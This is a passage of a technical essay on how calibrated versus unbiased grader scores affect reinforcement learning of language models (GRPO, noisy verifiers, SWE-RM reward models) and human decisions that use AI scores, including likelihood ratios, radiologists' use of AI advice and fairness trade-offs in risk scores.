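The condition that the information is fixed matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the answer with a score of 8 and a noise standard deviation of 2 was a worse choice than the answer with a score of 7 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, with calibrated estimates of 5.6 and 6.6 respectively.

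Now suppose that 8 and 7 are averages over a thousand independent gradings, each with that much noise. The true qualities are then very close to 8 and 7, and the first answer is better. A program that shrinks every grading separately produces averages of 5.6 and 6.6, which trains the policy toward the worse answer. Each shrunken score is calibrated, but it uses only one of the thousand gradings. Unbiased scores are therefore better when the noise is independent across gradings and training runs long enough to average it out, while posterior means are better when the errors are the same in every grading.

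### Which changes to the scores make a difference

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the average update. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so the gradients of their logarithms average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant still gives zero. Subtracting the group average from each score removes the constant exactly. A reward model can therefore score every answer to a prompt two points too high without affecting training, although a calibration test would count this as an error.

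Shrinking every score by the same factor B does have an effect if there is a KL penalty:

B × E[score] − β × KL = B × (E[score] − (β/B) × KL)

If uniform shrinkage multiplies every difference between scores by B, training has the same optimum as training on the original scores with the KL penalty coefficient raised from β to β/B. Suppose β is 1 and one answer scores two points more than another. Training to the optimum on the original scores multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by e², or about 7.4. With B = 0.5, the multiplier is only about 2.7, but the developer can undo this by halving β. Without a KL penalty, uniform shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate.

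Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, makes uniform shrinkage irrelevant in another way. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example with scores of 8, 6, 5 and 5, the advantages become 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Shrinking the scores halfway toward 5 halves both the undivided advantages and the standard deviation, so their ratios stay the same.

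Dividing by the standard deviation also removes a useful difference between prompts, because a calibrated grader's scores are more spread out when it can tell the answers apart. Suppose the grader can judge the answers to one prompt well and scores four of them 8, 5, 5 and 2. On another prompt it can hardly tell the answers apart, so its calibrated scores are 5.02, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.98. GRPO gives both groups advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this noticeably shrinks the advantages only when the scores are nearly identical.) With two answers per prompt, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, only the sign of the difference remains, so a lead of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a lead of five points.

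A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, its updates for the near-tie are 150 times smaller. The table shows how much one extra point of true quality adds to an answer's average advantage in large groups. It assumes that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and that the noise is fresh.

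| Scores and method | Noise standard deviation 0.5 | Noise standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated scores, Dr. GRPO | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Raw or calibrated scores, GRPO | 0.89 | 0.45 |

GRPO divides scores by their group's standard deviation, which multiplies the signal in raw scores by √B. This does part of the shrinkage on raw scores and undoes part of it on calibrated ones. Calibration therefore changes the result only if it shrinks some scores in a group more than others.

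Pass-or-fail scores have no near-ties, but the division still changes the weight of each prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of eight answers that split seven to one. The division raises the size of the odd answer's advantage from 0.875 to 2.6, whereas in an even split it raises the size of each answer's advantage from 0.5 to 1. The paper concludes that the formula responds most strongly to prompts where almost all the answers get the same score.

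That overstates the effect, because a lopsided group has only one such answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the total effect for large groups. If the policy passes with probability p, the update's strength is √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO. Both are highest at p = 0.5. The update for an even split is 1.5 times as strong as for a seven-to-one split under GRPO, and 2.3 times as strong under Dr. GRPO.

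As a result, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a prompt's success rate. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% therefore raises GRPO's objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The argument for the posterior mean assumed that every point of expected quality counts equally, which is not true across prompts under GRPO.

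Both methods have another distortion, even with a perfect grader. A group in which all answers pass or all fail gives no gradient, so the policy learns only from mixed groups. If a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, its success rate in mixed groups of four answers averages 27%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the resulting advantage estimates are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it. Gupta and Joshi summarise the effect as too little credit on hard prompts and too much on easy ones.

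### A verifier that passes wrong answers and fails right ones

Suppose a verifier passes wrong answers with probability f, its false-positive rate, and fails correct answers with probability m, its miss rate. Let the truth be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average verdict is f for a wrong answer and 1 − m for a correct one, so

expected verdict = f + (1 − f − m) × truth

Subtracting the group average removes f and leaves the true signal multiplied by 1 − f − m, which is called Youden's index, or J. If f is 0.1 and m is 0.2, J is 0.7 and the average update under Dr. GRPO is 70% of its full size. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and missed 10.4% of correct answers, so its J was about 0.90. An LLM verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and missed 16.2% of correct ones, so its J was about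 0.50.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, invert the formula to get an unbiased reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (1 − f − m)

With the same error rates, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0. No probability could be unbiased for this verifier, but these rewards can be, because they can lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

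A calibrated reward would be the probability that the answer is correct given the grader's verdict. If the policy is right half the time, this probability is 0.89 after a pass and 0.18 after a fail. The raw, corrected and calibrated rewards all take two values within a group, so each is a straight-line function of the others. Because of GRPO's division, all three train the policy identically.

Under Dr. GRPO the correction does change the updates, but if f and m are the same for every prompt, it only multiplies them all by 1/J. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and lowering β to β × J. When error rates differ between prompts, the correction also changes the prompts' relative influence. Without it, a prompt with a J of 0.2 has a quarter of the influence of one with a J of 0.8. Correcting gives both prompts equal weight, but it also amplifies the noise on the first prompt by widening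 the gap between a pass and a fail to 5.

GRPO cancels the correction, but noise still affects its updates. Errors add variance to the verdicts, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the updates smaller. El Mansouri and colleagues show that errors scale the updates by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, GRPO keeps 70% of the clean update on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but only 45% on one that it solves 5% of the time. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without verifier errors.

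They tested the correction under Dr. GRPO on grade-school maths problems, using one pair of error rates for all prompts. With f = 0.4 and m = 0.5, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%, compared with 74.3% under a perfect verifier. With a real reward model (estimated f = 0.02 and m = 0.39), Llama-3.2-1B improved from 52.5% to 59.2%. Since the correction here only rescales the rewards, a run with a lower β and a higher learning rate would show whether estimating the error rates contributed anything.

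El Mansouri and colleagues used a single random seed for these comparisons, and other results suggest that chance had a large effect on them. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, corrected training took Llama to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with no noise. They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. But they also ran GRPO with the corrected reward and the usual division, which by their own proof should match uncorrected GRPO. It scored 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 higher with another. They take the lower score as support for adjusting the standard deviation too, but because the two methods are equivalent, the difference is more likely to reflect variation between runs. The full correction gained about 2.7 points over uncorrected GRPO with both reward models, which is within that variation.

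### Experiments with noisy verdicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied the long-run effect of random errors by modelling GRPO as a competition between good and bad kinds of answer. In their model, the policy eventually gets everything right if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets steadily worse if J is negative. They also trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs, flipping verdicts at random, and found that learning again changed direction at J = 0.

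El Mansouri and colleagues, by contrast, proved that noise permanently lowers accuracy. Their proof includes a KL penalty, while the result of Rad and colleagues applies without one. The penalty matters because of the shrinkage described earlier. Under Dr. GRPO, a J of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the penalty's coefficient, β, and a policy with a stronger penalty stays closer to its starting model however long it trains. Without the penalty, the weaker signal only slows learning.

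The mix of errors also affects how fast training proceeds. As GRPO brings a policy close to perfect accuracy, nearly all verdicts agree, so their standard deviation falls, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining signal. Misses keep the standard deviation up, which limits this effect. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training ten times as long cuts the remaining errors a hundredfold if the verifier never misses a correct answer, but only tenfold if it sometimes does. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, false positives keep the standard deviation up. This may be one reason false positives did more harm in the programming experiment, where accuracy was low throughout. With J at 0.3, final accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were misses, compared with 20.8% under clean verdicts.

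Some models seem to tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the theory predicts no learning.

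Researchers disagree about why random rewards raised the model's scores. One explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could do this for only 3.8%. The gains also largely vanished on a newer exam. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how much noise training can withstand.

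Unlike random flips, errors from a wrong answer key don't average out. If the key lists 12 and the correct answer is 15, the verifier rewards every 12 and rejects every 15. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a wrong key only if the policy sometimes produces that answer. Otherwise every answer fails, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

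This helps explain some of the differences between experiments. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) made wrong keys by randomly changing the numbers in correct ones. Training still worked well with 60% of the keys wrong. With 90% wrong, it did worse than training on a single problem with a correct key, even though about 120 correct keys remained. So the wrong keys did some harm beyond wasting prompts.

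*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most frequent wrong answer as the wrong key, which the policy can certainly produce. With up to 30% of keys wrong, results mostly stayed close to clean training. Qwen's results in maths and science held up even with 70% wrong keys, but its results on graph problems got worse at 50%, as did Llama's results.

Changing the training algorithm does not seem to solve this problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained with wrong keys under Dr. GRPO and four other variants, and none did noticeably better than plain GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report from the same work that a correction for misses failed even when it used the true error rates. That fits the derivation above, which assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

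### SWE-RM: similar selection, different training

The work most relevant to whether calibration itself helps training is about coding agents, which fix software by reading files, editing them and running commands. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to read the full record of an agent's attempt and predict whether it had solved the task. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no".

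Two early versions, verifiers A and B, were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. They raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. But when they supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Two other measures did distinguish them. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, was 0.095 higher for A, and expected calibration error was three times as high for B. Best-of-N depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score in the group, so a verifier can work well for best-of-N and badly for training.

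A later experiment compared four rewards for training a 30-billion-parameter model. The hybrid reward was the final SWE-RM score plus 1 for passing the tests, 0 for failing them or −0.5 for not finishing. The model trained with it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained on test results alone. The table shows the percentages solved on four other benchmarks after the same training.

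| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with the poorly calibrated model reduced the policy's performance by a third or more on every benchmark, and by half on Terminal Bench. Shum and colleagues attribute such failures to both weak discrimination and poor calibration, but their experiments cannot separate the two. Verifier A was trained on attempts by several agents on several datasets, with two successes for every failure. Verifier B was trained on another model's attempts on one dataset, with one success for every four failures. Both training sets had 20,000 examples. The last row of the table shows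 a third model, trained on only 5,000.

More training data improved calibration. A reward model trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. But more data also helped the reward model separate successes from failures more clearly, so both properties again changed together.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating calibration. Changing the mix of training examples from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures raised ECE from 0.121 to 0.541 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, while AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738. Training a policy with each of those reward models would be informative, but a cleaner test would take a single reward model and distort its scores without changing their order, which alters ECE and leaves AUC unchanged.

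There is also reason to doubt that ECE was the main cause. The training method divided rewards by the group's standard deviation. When the score is the only reward, scores that are too high by the same amount or too spread out by the same factor give the same updates as calibrated ones, but ECE counts both as errors. In the hybrid reward, the spread matters because it sets the score's weight relative to the tests.

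### Does calibration give unbiased updates?

In an appendix, Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated reward model causes no systematic bias in the updates. Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, and let s be its score. They reason that calibration means E[c | s] = s, and therefore

E[s × ∇ log π(y)] = E[c × ∇ log π(y)]

The second equation does not follow from the first. The two sides differ by the average of (c − s) × ∇ log π(y). Calibration makes the error c − s average zero among answers with the same score, but those answers can differ in length, style and method, all of which affect the gradient ∇ log π(y). The updates are unbiased only if the error is uncorrelated with that gradient, which is a stronger condition.

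A constant score disproves the claim because it can be perfectly calibrated, yet the average update is zero and the policy learns nothing.

Calibrated scores can even train a policy in the wrong direction. Suppose that it writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones:

| | Short answers | Long answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7 | 40, of which 40 correct | 60, of which 30 correct | 100, of which 70 correct |
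| Score 0.3 | 60, of which 20 correct | 40, of which 10 correct | 100, of which 30 correct |
| Average score | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Share correct | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The scores in the last column are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But long answers score higher on average, so training makes them more common. If the policy ends up writing only long answers of this kind, its success rate falls from 50% to 40%.

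The appendix also claims that miscalibration always increases the variance of the updates, but a grader that gives every answer zero is badly miscalibrated and its updates have no variance.

A posterior mean meets the stronger condition only in expectation. Given the grader's information, its error on each answer averages zero over the possible truths, so nobody could use that information to predict which way the updates will be wrong. A particular reward model's actual errors may still correlate with something the policy can change. For pass-or-fail tasks, a developer can check for this by grouping answers by length, format or method and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers. In the example, this would show that the grader underrates short answers by 0.14 and overrates long ones by the same amount.

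## People who act on a grader's score

A person who receives a score usually weighs it against costs and against what she already knows. Suppose a reviewer must decide which changes to a program to inspect before it ships. A detector, which is a grader that looks for faults, reports on each change. Inspecting a sound change wastes one hour, and missing a fault costs nine. If p is the probability of a fault, inspection pays when

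p × 9 > (1 − p) × 1

that is, when p is above 10%. The general threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

The reviewer can apply this rule directly to calibrated probabilities. Among 100 changes scored at 12%, 12 are faulty on average, so inspecting them all wastes 88 hours on the sound changes and saves 108 on the faulty ones.

The rule doesn't work with an unbiased score. Suppose the detector flags 90% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. The correction for noisy verifiers then gives a flagged change an unbiased score of 1.12 and an unflagged one −0.06, no matter how rare faults are.

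The reviewer needs to know how rare faulty changes are. If 2% of changes are faulty, then among 1,000 changes the detector flags 18 of the 20 faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. About 27% of the flagged changes are faulty, so she should inspect them. If only one change in 1,000 is faulty, about 2% of the flagged changes are faulty, and she should ignore the flags. A flagged change has an unbiased score of 1.12 in both cases, so she can't decide from that score alone.

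### Different users, different thresholds

A developer often doesn't know the costs that each user of a grader faces. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define calibration from the users' side. Let p̂(X) be the predicted probabilities for case X, Y the real outcome, and Ŷ an outcome drawn at random from the prediction. A rule δ turns the prediction into an action, and ℓ is the resulting loss. The predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of losses and rules if every combination satisfies

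E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

The left side is the average loss a user would expect from the predictions alone, and the right side is the average loss she will actually suffer. If the set contains each user's best rule, a user who takes the action that looks best does at least as well, on average, as she would with any other user's rule, and she knows her average loss in advance.

Suppose a detector gives half of a batch of changes a score of 15% and the other half 45%, but 30% of each half are faulty. A reviewer with a 10% threshold correctly inspects them all and expects the right number of faults. A reviewer with a 40% threshold wrongly inspects the second half, because its scores are above her threshold but its actual fault rate is below it.

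With only two outcomes, predictions must be calibrated in the ordinary sense to serve users at every possible threshold. The new definition helps more when there are many outcomes, such as dozens of kinds of fault, because the data needed to check full calibration grow exponentially with the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues prove that if users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and categories. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for the assignment of predictions to actions that gives the largest average errors, then corrects the predictions for each action.

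The recalibration method was tested on images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. In an example where a hospital chooses whether to treat, the true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before recalibration, and nearly matched it afterwards. Over 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a better forecast of the losses. The method also helped on ordinary photographs with 1,000 categories, but less.

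These guarantees hold on average over a population and may fail in any individual case. They also hold only if the user acts on the prediction alone, which experts rarely do.

### A reviewer with her own prior

Suppose the detector's calibrated report of 27% reaches a reviewer whose team is less careful, so that 20% of its changes are faulty. Among 1,000 of these changes, the detector flags 180 of the 200 faulty ones and 40 of the 800 sound ones. The probability that a flagged change is faulty is therefore 180/220, or 82%.

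The calculation is easier with odds. A flag is 18 times as likely on a faulty change as on a sound one (90% against 5%), and this number is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the flag by the likelihood ratio:

- With a 2% base rate, odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, or 27%.
- With a 20% base rate, odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, or 82%.

The reviewer could make a serious mistake by treating the 27% as fresh evidence. It already includes the 2% base rate, so combining it with her own prior would count two priors. She would multiply her odds of 1 to 4 by 18/49 and conclude that the flag lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 8%. That is below her threshold, so she would ship a change that is probably faulty.

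To avoid this, she needs either the likelihood ratio or the prior behind the report. With the prior, she can divide the reported odds of 18 to 49 by the prior odds of 1 to 49 to get the likelihood ratio, 18. That ratio applies to her team only if the detector has the same error rates on her team's work. If her team's faults are subtler and the detector catches only half of them, the ratio is 10 and the right answer is 71%.

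Forensic scientists face the same problem, because a court has evidence that the expert hasn't seen. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, says a numerical likelihood ratio is preferable where there are enough data. This ratio is how much more probable the observations would be if one account were true than if the other were. The guidance leaves the judge or jury to decide which account is more likely to be true, because that depends on all the evidence. It also says that experts should not see irrelevant information such as a defendant's previous convictions. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025), which explains an international standard, calls the likelihood-ratio framework the logically correct framework for interpreting evidence.

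Likelihood ratios can lead to the prosecutor's fallacy. Someone who hears that a flag is 18 times as likely on a faulty change as on a sound one may conclude that the odds of a fault are 18 to 1, or about 95%. With a 2% base rate, the probability is only about 27%, and a reviewer with no estimate of her own is better off with that figure. A detector can serve reviewers with and without their own estimates by reporting the probability, the base rate it assumed and the likelihood ratio.

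### Evidence that both have seen

The multiplication also assumes that the reviewer's belief and the detector's flag are based on separate evidence. Suppose she has read a change, noticed a suspicious line and put the probability of a fault at 20%. If the detector flagged the change because of the same line, the flag adds no new evidence and her estimate should stay at 20%, but multiplying her odds by 18 would raise it to 82%.

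Radiologists seem to make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays, with and without an AI model's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Measured against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of the model's estimate and a radiologist's own was even more accurate.

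Seeing the model's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's by 18%, but did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. It improved accuracy when the model was confident that a condition was absent and reduced accuracy when the model was uncertain. Clinical history, which the model didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

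log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio for cases that look like this one to her. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, with b below d. They also used the likelihood ratio that would be right for someone who hadn't seen the X-ray.

Underweighting alone can't make a radiologist's decisions worse. It moves her belief in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever she changes a decision, the full evidence supports the change. Counting the same evidence twice can make her decisions worse, because it can move her belief further than the evidence justifies. Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

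*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") also finds that people underweight AI advice. The AI in that experiment gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability, so the problem extends beyond numerical reports.

A published likelihood ratio wouldn't correct for evidence that the reviewers and the detector share. To correct for it, a developer needs data on what reviewers thought before they saw the detector's report.

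### When a higher score should mean less worry

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that a reviewer with her own opinion may be unable to make the best use of a calibrated score. They assume she acts sensibly, meaning that a higher score never makes her less inclined to inspect. They prove that in some situations every policy that meets this assumption is worse than the best possible one, even if the score is perfectly calibrated and her own suspicions are informative.

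For example, the detector might give 100 changes a score of 40% and another 100 a score of 60%, with both scores calibrated.

| Reviewer's suspicion | Detector reports 40% | Detector reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 changes, 30 faulty (38%) | 20 changes, 2 faulty (10%) |
| High | 20 changes, 10 faulty (50%) | 80 changes, 58 faulty (73%) |
| All | 100 changes, 40 faulty | 100 changes, 60 faulty |

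This could happen if the detector often mistakes a certain harmless pattern for a fault and the reviewer recognises it. Suppose a missed fault now wastes three hours, so her threshold for inspecting is 25%. She should inspect everything except the 20 changes in the top right cell, where her suspicion is low and the score is 60%. But a sensible policy that inspects changes with low suspicion and a score of 40% must inspect these 20 too. Her best sensible policy is therefore to inspect every change, which takes 12 hours more in total than the ideal.

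The problem disappears if the probability of a fault never falls when either the score or her suspicion rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this alignment. They prove that if violations of alignment are small, some sensible policy comes close to the best one. A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the detector separately for each level of the reviewer's suspicion, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the detector would first need her opinion, and would then report 38% or 10% if her suspicion is low and 50% or 73% if it is high.

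They also analysed 15,063 judgments by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph. People did better with the AI's advice than without it on all four tasks, but with advice they beat the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the reason.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile. Participants saw 21 of the 65 cards, made a guess, saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could then change their minds. The experiment varied alignment, meaning how closely the AI's confidence matched people's own, by biasing which cards they saw. When their first guess was wrong, people in the two well-aligned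 groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the poorly aligned group.

Biasing the cards also changed what people knew, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner comparison, another group saw cards with the same bias as the poorly aligned group, but the AI's confidence was recalibrated to fit participants' own confidence. The recalibration improved the final guesses by only about two points.

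Alignment should also make a detector easier to learn to use. Suppose a reviewer has three levels of suspicion and the detector has 100 possible scores. Without alignment, she may have to learn the right action for 300 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that with alignment she needs to learn only three thresholds, one for each level of suspicion. Her total loss while learning then no longer grows with the number of possible scores.

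A calibrated display may not be the best way to train someone who will later work without the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with a model that was 94% accurate. One group saw probabilities that were too cautious for such an accurate model, another saw calibrated probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only the predicted category.

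When the novices later worked alone, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than before. Their calibration error, by a standard measure, fell from 0.063 to about 0.04. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups. Novices tend to be overconfident, and they apparently learned from the cautious display to use less extreme numbers. The experiment doesn't show which display leads to better decisions while novices are still using the AI.

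### Subtracting the average error

A reviewer who distrusts a grader might compare its past scores with how the answers turned out, then subtract the average difference from new scores. Project planners call this reference class forecasting, and the UK Department for Transport has used it to adjust cost estimates. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) analyzes the effects of this correction when the records mainly cover cases that people accepted.

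In the running example, true quality averages 5 and an unbiased raw score has a shrinkage factor of 0.5. The reviewer wants to accept answers with an expected quality of at least 6, so the right cutoff is a raw score of 7. At first she takes the scores at face value and accepts everything from 6 up. The true quality of the accepted answers is on average 0.92 below their scores, so she subtracts 0.92 from every score, which raises her raw-score cutoff to 6.92.

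The answers she now accepts have higher scores, and higher scores overstate quality by more. She therefore calculates a larger correction from her records, which raises the cutoff again. The process settles at a correction of 1.56 and a cutoff of 7.56, so she rejects answers that are worth accepting. (Antler and Bachi's figure for the same case corresponds to a cutoff just below 7.34, but their equations give 7.56.) Even if earlier reviewers had all used the right cutoff of 7, she would calculate a correction of 1.32 from their records and set a cutoff of 7.32.

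Complete records wouldn't help, because they would show an average error of zero and she would go back to the face-value cutoff of 6. The underlying mistake is subtracting the same amount from every score. Subtracting 1.56 turns a raw 7.6 into about 6.0 when it should be 6.3, and a raw 10 into 8.4 when it should be 7.5.

The crude correction is still much better than none. Suppose the gain from accepting an answer is its true quality minus 6. Per 1,000 answers considered, taking scores at face value then loses 20 points, the crude correction gains 20, and the right cutoff gains 25.

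A better method is to group the accepted answers by score and find the average quality at each score. This works even though the records are incomplete, because the reviewer chose the answers by score alone. If the grader is calibrated, the average error is zero whatever cutoff she uses, so even the crude method leaves the scores unchanged.

The grouping must use the scores that decided acceptance. Antler and Bachi contrast their result with a model by Philippe Jehiel, in which the records contain outcomes but not the original scores. A decision-maker scores the old cases again and looks for those whose new score matches the current case's score. These old cases also scored high the first time, so they are better on average than a new case with the same score, and she becomes too optimistic and sets her cutoff too low. A developer who tests a new grader only on answers that an old one accepted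 could make the same mistake.

### Equal answers from unequal sources

A grader that uses all the available information will take account of who wrote an answer. Suppose a strong model's answers average 6 in quality and a weak model's average 4, with a standard deviation of 1 for each model's answers and for the grader's noise. If each model writes an answer that is truly worth 7, the raw scores average 7 for both. The calibrated scores average 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 for the strong model's answer and 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 for the weak model's.

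Hiding the source removes the difference but creates another problem. If both models write the same number of answers, a grader that is calibrated over the whole pool but doesn't know the source should estimate about 6.4 for any answer with a raw score of 7. Equally good answers then get the same score on average. But among answers with a raw score of 7, the weak model's are worth 5.5 on average and the strong model's 6.5. A reader who knows the source has good reason to trust the score less when the weak model wrote the answer.

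Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable for yes-or-no outcomes. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the property in question get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

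The last two conditions are weaker than unbiasedness, since they require the averages to match each other but not the truth. Even so, all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of those with the property and y the average score of those without it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

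y = p × (1 − x + y)

If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, this can hold for both only if 1 − x + y = 0. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

For example, when the detector's reports are calibrated for each team, sound changes get an average score of 1.5% if they come from the team with a 2% fault rate and 6.5% if they come from the team with a 20% fault rate. Faulty changes from the same teams average 24% and 74%, respectively.

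The theorem came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. Critics showed it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. Others replied that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups. The theorem shows that both can be true at once. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one condition over the others.

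The case for calibration within groups is that a score should mean the same thing for every group. Otherwise, the person using it has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. The case for equal averages is that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. For example, a defendant who would not reoffend should not get a higher score than a similar defendant from another group.

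What a grader should report depends largely on whether the score guides a decision about the answer or rewards its author. A reviewer with limited time should inspect more changes from a fault-prone team, and calibrated scores that account for the team's record help her do so. But if a manager uses the same scores to set pay, a careful programmer on that team loses money because of colleagues' mistakes. When scores set pay, the grader should judge the work without knowing the team.

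Better evidence reduces the conflict. If the noise in the first example had a standard deviation of 0.5, the calibrated scores for the two answers worth 7 would average 6.8 and 6.4, a gap of 0.4 points instead of 1.

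## Averaging graders and estimating pass rates

Averaging several graders' scores for the same answer also gives better evidence. Suppose an answer is truly worth 8 in the running example, where true quality has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Nine graders score it with independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their raw scores average 8, give or take a third of a point. If each grader first shrinks its score halfway to 5, the nine scores average about 6.5. A hundred such graders would also average about 6.5, because averaging cancels the noise but not the shrinkage, as with repeated gradings in training.

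Averaging first and shrinking afterwards is better. The noise in an average of nine raw scores has a variance of 1/9, so the shrinkage factor rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, and an average of 8 becomes 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7. Someone who receives only the shrunken scores can get the same estimate by averaging them and multiplying the average's distance from 5 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, but this requires knowing how noisy the graders were and how much they shrank their scores.

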